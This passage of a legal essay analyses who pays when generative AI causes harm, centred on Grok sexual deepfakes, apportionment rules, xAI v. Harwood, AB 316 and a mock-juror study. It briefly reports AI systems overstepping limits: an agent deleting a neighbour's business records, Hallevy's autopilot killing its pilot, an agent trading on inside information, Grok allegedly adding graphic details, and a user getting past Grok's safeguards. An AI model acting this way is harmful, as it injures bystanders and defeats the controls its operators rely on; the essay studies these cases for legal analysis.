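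Texas already has a limited version of such a statute, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. It forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful deepfakes. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company is not liable under it merely because somebody else used its system in a forbidden way. Almost no developer builds a general-purpose model with a sole intent of any kind, so the Act is unlikely to affect developers of these models.

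SB 3444, a bill introduced in Illinois in 2026, would shield developers of the most expensive models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. But publishing a report is much easier than building a safeguard that works, and the bill would not help or hinder the victim of a single deepfake.

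The case for shielding a developer from liability is fairly strong where it has little control over how its model is used, as with a downloaded model. A penalty of $500,000 for each use could bankrupt a small developer for what strangers did. Large companies may respond by withdrawing lawful features from a whole state, as xAI said it would in Minnesota. Supporters of a shield also worry that each state will write different rules for the same model.

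A liability shield is much harder to justify for a hosted service. It would protect the company that made the picture and could have refused to, and the victim could sue only the requester, who is often anonymous or abroad.

It is also unclear whether the White House's proposal would override a law like HF 1606. Minnesota could argue that the law penalises xAI for its own conduct in supplying and running the tool. xAI could answer that nothing unlawful happens until a user asks for the picture. Congress could avoid that dispute by limiting the shield to models that people download and run themselves, since the developer then has no part in making the picture.

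## How are damages divided between requester and provider?

Suppose a woman wins her case against the man who requested a fake nude of her and the companies that supplied the model. The court still has to decide how much she can collect from each of them. The rule it uses to divide the damages makes little difference if they can all pay. It matters much more when the requester has no money or can't be found, because either the victim goes without his share or the companies pay it. Insurance rarely helps, since household policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder caused on purpose.

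### Dividing a $1,000,000 award

Suppose the award is $1,000,000 and the jury assigns 70% of the fault to the requester, who has no money, 20% to the developer and 10% to the deployer. Both companies can pay.

Under several liability, each party pays only its own percentage. The developer pays $200,000 and the deployer $100,000, so the victim collects $300,000 and does not recover the other $700,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect up to $1,000,000 in total, either all from one company or part from each.

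Joint and several liability can be very hard on a party that did little wrong. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a study of mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this a liability "cliff", because a company with no fault owes nothing while a company with 1% of the fault may owe everything. *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987) concerned a woman whose fiancé injured her by driving into the back of her car on a racing ride. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages.

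Many states have since adopted compromises. Under a threshold rule, a party is jointly liable only if its fault reaches a set level, most often 50% or 51%. In the example only the requester reaches it, and he has no money, so the victim again collects $300,000. Threshold rules will rarely help victims of deliberate misuse, because juries tend to put most of the fault on the person who meant to do harm. A small difference in fault can also greatly change what a developer owes. A developer with 49% of the fault would owe $490,000, while one with 50% could owe the full $1,000,000.

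Another compromise is to divide the share of a party that cannot pay among the others in proportion to their fault. The developer is twice as much at fault as the deployer, so it takes two-thirds of the unpaid $700,000. In total, the developer then owes about $666,667 and the deployer about $333,333. If the victim was partly at fault, she usually absorbs part of the shortfall too.

In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as lost earnings and medical bills, but each is liable for distress and humiliation only in proportion to its fault. If $100,000 of the $1 million award were for lost earnings and therapy, the victim could collect all of that from a defendant who was 30% at fault, but only 30% of the remaining $900,000. The rule helps someone whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her less than it helps someone with a broken leg, because most of her loss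 is humiliation.

| Rule | Most the developer can owe | Most the deployer can owe | Victim collects in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Proportional reallocation | $666,667 | $333,333 | $1,000,000 |
| 50% threshold | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| California's rule, with $100,000 of economic loss | $280,000 | $190,000 | $370,000 |

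The argument for several liability is that nobody should pay for more than their own fault. The argument for joint liability is that someone has to bear the loss when a wrongdoer can't pay, and the victim usually deserves it least. The victim never chose to deal with the requester, whereas the company that runs a hosted model accepted him as a customer. The developer of a downloaded model has a stronger case for several liability, since it never dealt with the requester either.

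The apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2000) sets out these approaches as alternatives without choosing between them. Frank Vandall, a law professor, called it "a thinly veiled attempt by the Reporters to accomplish tort reform judicially". He complained that its drafters wanted judges to make changes that not every state's legislature would pass.

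English and German law start from joint liability. If Jess Asato wins her claim against xAI in London, she will normally be able to collect full damages without finding the users who wrote the prompts. UK data protection law, on which she partly relies, also makes each controller liable for all the damage unless it proves that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage.

### Comparing an intentional wrong with a careless one

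Jurors can compare two careless drivers by how far each fell short of reasonable driving, but they have no common scale for comparing a man who set out to humiliate a colleague with a company whose filter was poor. If they compare them anyway, they are likely to put nearly all the fault on the man, and under several liability the victim then gets very little from the company.

In the Indiana case *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013, FindLaw), a former employee of an Indianapolis motel killed a guest, and the guest's estate sued the owner for failing to protect him. The jury assessed the damages at $2,070,000 and put 97% of the fault on the killer, 2% on the owner and 1% on the guest. The owner therefore owed 2% of the damages, or $41,400.

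The estate wanted the courts to adopt section 14 of the apportionment volume. Under that section, anyone liable for failing to protect a person from the "specific risk" of an intentional wrong must answer jointly for the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as their own (Indiana Courts, 2013, quoting the estate's brief). The state's Court of Appeals had adopted the section (Indiana Courts, 2012), but Indiana's Supreme Court refused to. It held that the state's comparative fault statute let the jury assign fault to the killer and made the owner pay only his own share.

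Section 14 seems the better rule for this kind of case. The owner had a duty to guard against criminals, and without the section, the worse the criminal's conduct, the less the owner pays for failing in that duty. Under the section, an owner with 2% of the fault ends up paying almost the whole award, which is a real drawback. But the killer's 97% measures how wicked he was, and a court can learn little from it about how much harm better security would have prevented.

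In the $1,000,000 example, if a state with several liability adopted section 14, the victim could collect up to $900,000 from the developer, for its own 20% share plus the requester's 70%. She could collect up to $800,000 from the deployer. Together, the two companies would cover the full award.

Section 14 would apply to a provider only if the victim first proved the provider liable and the "specific risk" was one it should have guarded against. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. X.AI* have a good argument on the second point, because they allege that Grok lacked safeguards against exactly what its users did. It is harder to argue that the developer of a general assistant failed to guard against a specific risk when a user put together a plan from a series of ordinary questions.

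Other states differ on whether to compare intentional wrongs with negligence at all. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), Utah's Supreme Court held that juries must count intentional wrongs when they divide fault. The parents of a disabled child had sued a care company over sexual abuse by one of its employees, and the ruling let the company argue that part of the fault was the abuser's. Florida's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), after an unknown gunman shot a man in a shop's car park. It held that the gunman's share of fault could not reduce what the shop and the landlord owed for poor security.

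Florida's legislature reversed that rule for property owners in 2023, but not for other defendants. The rule could therefore still help the widow who is suing OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting. If it applies to her claim and she proves that OpenAI was negligent, the company could not use the gunman's much greater fault to reduce the damages it owes.

Providers that knowingly help a requester benefit less from these arguments. Under section 15 of the apportionment volume, people who commit a wrong together, including anyone who aids and abets it, are jointly liable for one another's shares. Linda Hamilton, who kept the burglar's accounts in *Halberstam*, was liable for the whole award along with him. The operator of an undressing app would also be liable for the whole award, however much of the fault a jury assigned to its customer.

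### Contribution, indemnity and Colorado's rule

A party that pays more than its share can ask the others to reimburse the excess, which lawyers call contribution. Suppose the victim collects the whole $1,000,000 from the developer. The requester then owes the developer $700,000, and the deployer owes it $100,000. Because the requester can't pay, many courts would make the deployer bear part of the requester's share too, and the two companies would end up paying the same amounts as under reallocation. But the developer has to pay first and then pursue the deployer, which may have gone out of business.

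If the deployer settles early for $50,000, the amount subtracted from the $1 million award depends on the state. Some states subtract the settlement, which leaves the developer liable for $950,000 under joint and several liability. Others subtract the deployer's 10% share, which leaves $900,000, so the victim loses $50,000 by having settled for less than that share.

Indemnity moves the entire loss from one party to another. It can arise by law, as when a shop that paid damages over a defective toaster recovers them from the manufacturer. A deployer that resold a defective model without changing it could make a similar claim against the developer. More often, companies agree on indemnity in a contract. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers and deployers are usually corporations able to bargain over these risks in advance. For Grok, the split between xAI and X Corp. matters less than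 it would between unrelated companies, because SpaceX owns both.

Colorado has limited how developers and deployers can divide liability by contract, but only for discrimination claims. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide fault between them according to their "relative fault" when an automated tool has materially influenced an unlawfully discriminatory decision about matters such as jobs, housing or loans. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. The statute generally voids any contract term that makes one company cover liability for the other's conduct. It does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law allows.

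The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers only discrimination claims, so it does not help the victim of a deepfake. It has no rule for a requester's share of damages, and it excludes general chatbots that are not marketed for the decisions it covers, provided their terms forbid that use. Its ban on indemnities concerns contracts between developers and deployers, so it does not affect the terms that providers impose on ordinary users.

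### Terms of service

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood on 6 November 2025. Two people separately answered the same questions about each service, and a colleague with experience of legal terms settled their disagreements. All six services made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the rules and liable for those outputs, particularly when other people complain, and none of the providers accepted liability for them.

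Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot control the outputs they are held responsible for. The provider chooses the training data and adds its own instructions to each prompt, and the terms didn't explain how a user could prevent a forbidden output. This objection is strong when someone asks an ordinary question and gets libel or a copied article, but much weaker when someone asks for a sexual picture of a real woman and gets it. The study covers only what the terms contain, so it does not establish how often providers enforce them or whether courts would let them.

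Courts in the European Union might not enforce a provider's standard term on damages against a consumer. Under the EU's directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Judges assess the term as of the time the consumer accepted it. The rule is meant to protect people who did nothing wrong, but it could therefore also protect someone who later made unlawful images deliberately.

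A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the terms cannot reduce the claim of a victim who never used the service. But many victims have accounts. In the deepfake class action, xAI tried unsuccessfully to move the case from California to Texas by holding three plaintiffs to X's terms. It argued that they had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and kept using X, according to KQED. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had changed the terms during the lawsuit.

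### *xAI v. Harwood*

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, in a federal court in Texas for breaking its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Harwood, a South Carolina man, was already facing eight charges of sexually exploiting minors. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports the allegation that between December 2025 and February 2026 he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and had Grok make sexual images from them. xAI says that he opened accounts under false names, that Grok refused many of his requests, and that he found ways around its safeguards.

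xAI wants damages, without naming a figure, and a permanent ban on his using Grok, as Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, reports. It also wants a declaration that he broke the terms, according to Maruf, in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*. The company says that his conduct exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage".

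The most unusual request is that Harwood cover xAI's costs and losses if his victims sue the company. It relies on a clause that Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes in full. Users agree to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" xAI against claims connected with their use of the service, their outputs or their breach of the terms. In practice, this means paying for the company's lawyers and whatever a court orders it to pay. If the clause worked as written, a requester would owe xAI even the 20% or 30% of an award that a jury had assigned to xAI for its own carelessness.

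In its complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control", as quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026). This description fits poorly with the rest of xAI's case, which relies on Grok's refusals, and on the company's own suspensions and reports to the authorities, to show that it tried to prevent abuse. A tool that is supposed to refuse some requests isn't neutral between them. Asato also disputes the description. According to Claims Journal, she says xAI has admitted in her case that it rewrote users' requests to add graphic details and published the results from its own account.

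Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do online. He still found the suit troubling because the complaint leaves out xAI's part in building and promoting the feature. He also pointed out that the same argument would let xAI sue a user who broke its terms without breaking any law. Tech Brew compares the case with Microsoft's 2024 suit against a group it accused of stealing access keys to reach its image generator. Nothing suggests that Harwood broke into Grok, so xAI is suing over the use of a service it had offered him.

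The breach looks fairly easy to prove if the allegations are true, because xAI's terms forbid sexualising children and undressing real people. The indemnity is much more doubtful. Under *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), Texas courts do not make one party pay for another's negligence unless the contract requires it in specific terms. The clause Techdirt quotes covers "any and all claims" but doesn't mention xAI's own negligence. If Texas law applies, Harwood could argue that the clause doesn't cover a suit in which a victim blames xAI for poor safeguards, the kind of suit xAI has most reason to worry about.

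xAI must also show that Harwood agreed to the terms. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled, in a different user's privacy case, that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of them (Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). The Texas court does not have to follow that ruling, and Harwood may have seen different screens. The court could also decide that the request is premature, since Masnick found no sign in July that any of Harwood's victims had sued xAI.

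Even if xAI wins completely, it might recover little, because Harwood can pay only what he has. Any money xAI collects from him would also be unavailable to his victims. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these points. Claims Journal mentioned the suit on 20 November without reporting a decision.

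## What happens to the blame people put on the model?

A jury can divide fault among the requester, the provider and the victim, but it cannot give the model a share. Many people blame the model anyway. In a 2026 experiment, some people who learned that the model could not bear fault moved part of its share to the requester or the victim rather than the provider. Courts and legislators have mostly dealt with the separate risk that a company might blame its own model to avoid paying.

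### Why a model cannot be a defendant

Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company, can be sued or prosecuted. A model is property. Mukherjee and Chang compare it to an animal, since someone bitten by a dog sues the owner and not the dog. Courts have also refused to extend legal rights to animals and machines. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a monkey could not sue over the copyright in its selfies, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) another held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. Idaho and Utah have statutes that expressly deny personhood to AI.

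A legislature could still decide to make a model a legal person. Companies don't have minds or bodies either, and the Supreme Court upheld a railroad company's criminal conviction in 1909. But a court can seize a company's assets, and a model owns nothing. Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman law let slaves, who were not legal persons, trade with a fund that their master allowed them to manage. The master owed creditors no more than the fund was worth, unless he had ordered the transaction himself. If the law treated models this way and xAI put $1 million in a fund for Grok, victims might have to share that $1 million however much harm they suffered. Legal personality could therefore protect the provider more than the victims.

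Most serious crimes also require a guilty mind, as Schultz (2025) points out in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Courts have no established way to find one in a model, so Florida's attorney general could only say what charge ChatGPT would face if it were a person.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the discount.

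In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ruled for Moffatt because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

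The phrase "separate legal entity", which people often quote as Air Canada's own words, is the tribunal's summary of an argument the airline never explained. The argument was also weak, because companies are normally liable for what their human agents tell customers too.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is only modest authority. Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. The legal scholar Steve Hedley told a mailing list of academics that it was "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a generative model. Moffatt was also an honest customer, so the airline had no wrongdoer to blame. The ruling therefore does not rebut xAI's usual defence that its users are responsible.

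### California's AB 316

In California, neither a provider nor a requester who is sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system can argue in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system.

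The law may not change the outcome of many cases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the excuse as a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California and that would probably fail. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill (2025) found no defendant who had used it successfully, and noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case.

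Industry groups objected that the bill might stop a company from presenting any evidence about how its AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". xAI can therefore still blame the people who wrote the prompts.

The exception for foreseeability also lets a developer argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, which is close to the forbidden argument that the model acted by itself. In May 2025 the Assembly committee quoted an analysis that expected the bill to rule out claims that an AI system acted unforeseeably, but the amended text makes that reading harder to defend. The exception should matter little for sexual deepfakes, because companies have known about this kind of misuse for years.

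### An experiment with mock jurors

AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the model, but it does not stop jurors from privately doing so. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame in November 2026, with 199 Americans recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, and each case involved a loss of $100,000:

- A fan cloned an influencer's voice and shared recordings in which she seemed to have been kidnapped. A scammer used one of them to trick her husband.
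- A man passed on an AI diet plan to a friend and added his own advice to fast. The friend ignored a warning about kidney conditions and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to a chatbot. The company trained its AI system on the file, and other users then obtained long excerpts.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbour's business records from the server they shared.

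In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the provider and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned some of the legal rules for converting fault into payments and gave a final answer. A calculator showed them what each side would pay or receive.

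Of the 190 participants whose answers to both cases passed the attention checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. Participants blamed the system much more often in the cases of the leaked novel and the deleted records, where the provider's system had helped cause the loss. One participant gave the system 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Participants who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they used in daily life were barely more likely to blame the system, so the blame does not seem to come mainly from thinking of AI as a person.

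### Where the blame went

Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 records, each containing one person's answers about one case. Nguyen and colleagues measured in two ways how much of that blame moved to the victim or the user, a shift they call leakage.

The absolute measure assumes that the provider should take over the system's entire share of the blame, so any blame the victim or user gains counts as leakage. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 records (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17.

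Under the proportional measure, everyone else's share should grow at the same rate to fill the gap, and leakage means that the victim or user gained more than this. It occurred in 26 of 95 records (27%), excluding two in which the system had received all the fault.

Three participants show the difference. In the case of the leaked novel, each first gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the provider, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The last two columns apply the legal rules to their new answers, assuming the loss is $100,000 and the user cannot pay.

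| Participant | New shares: victim, provider, user | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Victim collects under several liability | Victim collects under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10%, 55%, 35% | None | None | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | 12%, 47%, 41% | 8 points | None | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | 25%, 30%, 45% | 25 points | About 17 points | $30,000 | $75,000 |

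P167 moved the system's whole share to the provider. P099 kept the other three shares in their original proportions, equivalent to dividing each by 0.85. P033 gave the provider less fault than at the start, even though the system's share was now being redistributed.

The 27% figure is better evidence than the 73% figure that people turn against victims and users. The 73% includes P099, who may simply have scaled up their earlier answer. It still shows how often the provider ends up with less blame than it would under a rule that made it answer for its system. Both percentages cover only participants who had blamed the system. Leakage by the proportional measure occurred in about 7% of all records that passed the checks.

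### Would joint liability solve the problem?

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI and unintentionally contributes to a harm that a court cannot divide. The victim could then collect the user's share from the provider. In the table's example, with P033 as the juror, the victim would collect $75,000 instead of $30,000. But the victim would still lose compensation for the extra 15 points of fault that P033 had moved to them.

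One objection to the proposal is that jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company if they know it could then owe all the damages. The third phase of the experiment tested this. Some participants learned a rule with a threshold at which the amount owed changes sharply, such as joint liability for a provider with at least 51% of the fault, or no damages for a victim with at least 50%. Others learned only rules without thresholds.

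Few participants changed their answers enough to cross a threshold. This happened in 10 of 258 records among those who had learned such a rule and 3 of 131 among the others. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect by itself, but together they increased the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 7.6).

Some of the changes look strategic. One participant raised the provider's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, explaining that the company might have promised to keep the data safe, although there was no such promise in the case. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. None of the participants who explained their changes mentioned the money. The small number of changes that crossed a threshold suggests that jurors rarely manipulate their findings, but the experiment is too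 small to rule out a moderate effect for any one rule.

Courts could also deal with leakage by treating the model like an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the 64% total made the employer jointly liable under the state's 60% threshold. If jurors could give a model a share and the court added it to the provider's, P099 and P033 would have reached the same result as P167. This would protect the victim from leakage in both directions. Providers would reasonably object that part of a model's apparent fault may come from what the user told it to do.

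The experiment has important limits as evidence about deliberate misuse. In all four cases the user meant no harm to the victim, and a man who sets out to humiliate a colleague would probably get much more of the blame. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and answered alone online after reading a one-paragraph description, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and have to persuade one another. No comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list, so some of the change in participants' answers may be ordinary inconsistency.

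### Hallevy's three models of criminal liability

Some scholars think criminal law should give the model a larger role. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three ways to deal with a crime that involves an AI system.

Under what he calls perpetration via another, the system is an innocent agent, like the poisoner's nurse, and the perpetrator is the person who programmed or used it for the crime. The result is the same as under existing law for a requester who deliberately makes an unlawful picture.

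The natural-probable-consequence model applies to people who did not plan the crime that occurred. Hallevy imagines an automatic pilot that is programmed to protect its mission and kills the human pilot for trying to turn back. The programmers never wanted a death, but they may be liable if they should have foreseen it. Prosecutors could use this model against a careless developer whom they could not convict as an accessory, but carelessness is enough for only a few serious crimes, such as some forms of manslaughter. If the developer intended some other crime, Hallevy would also hold the developer responsible for the further crime, but the Model Penal Code does not make accomplices liable on that basis.

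Under the direct liability model, an AI system is guilty if it carries out the forbidden act with the required mental state. Hallevy argues that a system can have knowledge by receiving and processing information, and intent by having a goal. He suggests deletion as the equivalent of a death sentence and a period out of use as the equivalent of prison. But a program can process information and pursue a goal without understanding that anything is wrong, and the loss from deleting it falls on its owner and users. A regulator could order a company to withdraw a dangerous model without first convicting the model.

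Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider punishing an AI system when it causes serious harm and no identifiable person behind it has committed a crime. They argue that such punishment could be made coherent, partly by analogy with companies, but conclude that it would require radical changes and that improving the laws for people would work better. A criminal law professor writing in the Daily Journal after the Florida State University shooting proposes prosecutions based on a chatbot's "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind. He leaves open whom the state would punish, which is the hardest part of the proposal.

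### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. The maker of a machine that learns cannot fully predict its behaviour, so Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

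This argument is weak for a requester who gets the picture he asked for, because he intended it. It is not much stronger for the provider. xAI could not have predicted a particular picture of a particular woman, but it had foreseen this kind of misuse, and negligence law generally requires no more foresight than that.

The gap is more serious when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, commits a crime that nobody requested. The post *The threat of AI crimes are under-appreciated* gives the example of an agent that trades on inside information after a user tells it to "make me lots of money". The user did not intend a crime, and perhaps nobody at the provider did either. A prosecutor who has to prove intent may have nobody to charge, although a victim could still sue for negligence.

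Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that Matthias combined several problems that need different solutions. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In Grok's case, an award of damages could settle who pays without anyone explaining why the model made a picture. It also would not ensure that engineers see it as their job to prevent the next one, which is roughly what active responsibility means.

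Other philosophers doubt that the gap exists, because many people contribute to an AI system and several may be at fault at once. The survey *Responsibility Gaps* defines such a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility moral theories can assign and how much people feel someone should bear. On that definition, the feeling could sometimes be mistaken, since some harms are accidents. The mock jurors show that the feeling still matters in court, because people who are sure that somebody must be at fault may blame the victim.

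### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to use a model's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it, without making the model a legal person. They call this approach operational agency. A court would treat the system's goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a measure of care. It would then trace how the developer, anyone who later modified the model, the deployer and the user each influenced the result, and divide responsibility among them.

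In one example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer can say that it built a general tool. Under operational agency, a court would ask what the system was designed to pursue and whether anything in it was supposed to stop the copying.

The framework is most useful for judging whether the provider took enough care. Suppose an expert sends an image model the same request 1,000 times, asking it to undress a woman. If the model complies 900 times, its safeguards were plainly poor. If it complies only once, that suggests the requester was lucky or persistent. Lawyers can already present such tests in a negligence or product liability case, so the framework mainly makes the testing more systematic.

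It works much less well for intent. Developers often fail to get the behaviour they want from a model, and the framework exists because models are unpredictable. A court that inferred the developer's purpose from the model's apparent goal could convict people for something they had tried to prevent. The Replika chatbot's praise for Jaswant Singh Chail's plan to kill the Queen may be evidence that the chatbot was badly designed, but it is not evidence that anyone at the company wanted her dead.

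## Which rules give developers reason to build refusal and friction?

Liability for past harm also affects what companies build next, because a provider that expects to pay for unlawful pictures has a reason to spend money on preventing them. More liability is not always better, since a filter strict enough to stop nearly every abuser also blocks people with lawful requests. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for accidents, and their work suggests that providers should at least pay for harm when they left out a safeguard that was worth its cost. Providers that pay only a small share of the harm may build no safeguards, while a huge penalty for every picture may lead them to refuse far too many requests or shut the feature down.

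### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Under Judge Learned Hand's test, a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish translation of a *Yale Law Journal* article, proposed that courts stop doing this calculation. A court would ask only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", would bear the loss and could decide which precautions were worth paying for.

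The requester can avoid the harm without spending anything, by not asking for the picture. But a man who wants to humiliate a colleague gives no weight to her humiliation, so he is badly placed to weigh it against anything else. Calabresi's earlier definition of the cheapest cost avoider supposes that the loss falls on some arbitrary person, who may pay others to behave differently. The cheapest cost avoider is whoever it would be most worthwhile to pay. Paying potential abusers one at a time would be hopeless and would attract more of them, whereas a single payment to xAI for a better filter could protect thousands of people.

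Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that the party best placed to weigh the costs may not be the one best placed to act. In that case, they say, a court has to compare the parties' advantages. This split often occurs when the developer and the deployer are different companies. The developer may know more about what the model can produce, while the deployer can see the accounts and close them.

### When the requester cannot pay

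Making the requester pay does little good if he has no money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is an economic analysis of wrongdoers who cannot pay what they owe. In it, a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care and engage in too much risky activity. The remedies Shavell discusses include compulsory insurance, criminal penalties, and extending liability to someone else who has assets and can control what the wrongdoer does. A company that hosts a model usually has both the assets and the control, but the developer of a downloaded model has little control over its use.

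The same problem affects small providers. Shavell shows that people with limited assets are more likely to take proper care under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful person owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only reduces their chance of having to pay.

Negligence also has a drawback, which *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates with taxi drivers who drive carefully but still injure some pedestrians. Under negligence, the drivers do not pay for those injuries, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, drivers raise fares to cover the injuries. An image service with a reasonable filter will likewise be too cheap if the people it still harms bear their own losses.

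Shavell also considers accidents that both the injurer and the victim can help prevent. He proves that no liability rule based on their care and the harm done can lead both to choose the right level of activity, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. People depicted in sexual deepfakes can do little to prevent them, short of keeping their photographs off the internet, but the same problem arises between requester and provider if they divide the damages, because each then pays only part. Criminal law helps because imprisoning the requester does not reduce what the provider owes.

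*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a model of an online platform that connects users with firms, some of which are harmful. The platform would not need to be liable if harmful firms could pay for all the harm they do. If they cannot, making the platform pay for the rest gives it more reason to raise its prices and to invest in finding and blocking harmful firms. In the version of the model that Spier (2023) presented at the US Federal Trade Commission, the users are bystanders who never agreed to deal with the firms. For generative misuse, one can treat requesters as the firms and the people in the pictures as the bystanders. A higher price is then a form of friction, and detecting and blocking corresponds to refusals and bans.

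Spier also assumes that harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe ones, which creates a problem for paywalls. In an invented example, an abuser would pay up to $50 for a picture and a lawful user up to $20. A $25 fee drives away the lawful user and keeps the abuser. But if paying by card makes the abuser traceable, and he expects punishment equivalent to a $40 loss, the picture is worth only $10 to him. A $15 fee then deters him without losing the lawful user. The example suggests that a paywall deters abusers mainly by identifying them.

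Zennyo (2023) finds in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* that a platform that takes on liability weakens its sellers' reasons to invest in safety. Mandatory liability is also less likely to benefit consumers when sellers cannot pay, but more likely to do so if the platform can screen those sellers. The victims in the paper are customers who buy the goods, not strangers, so the results do not carry over directly to generative models. They suggest that holding a provider liable is most useful when the provider can tell good requests from bad ones.

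### Gatekeepers

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) gave the name "gatekeeper liability" to the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. His examples include accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A model that refuses a prompt withholds cooperation in much the same way.

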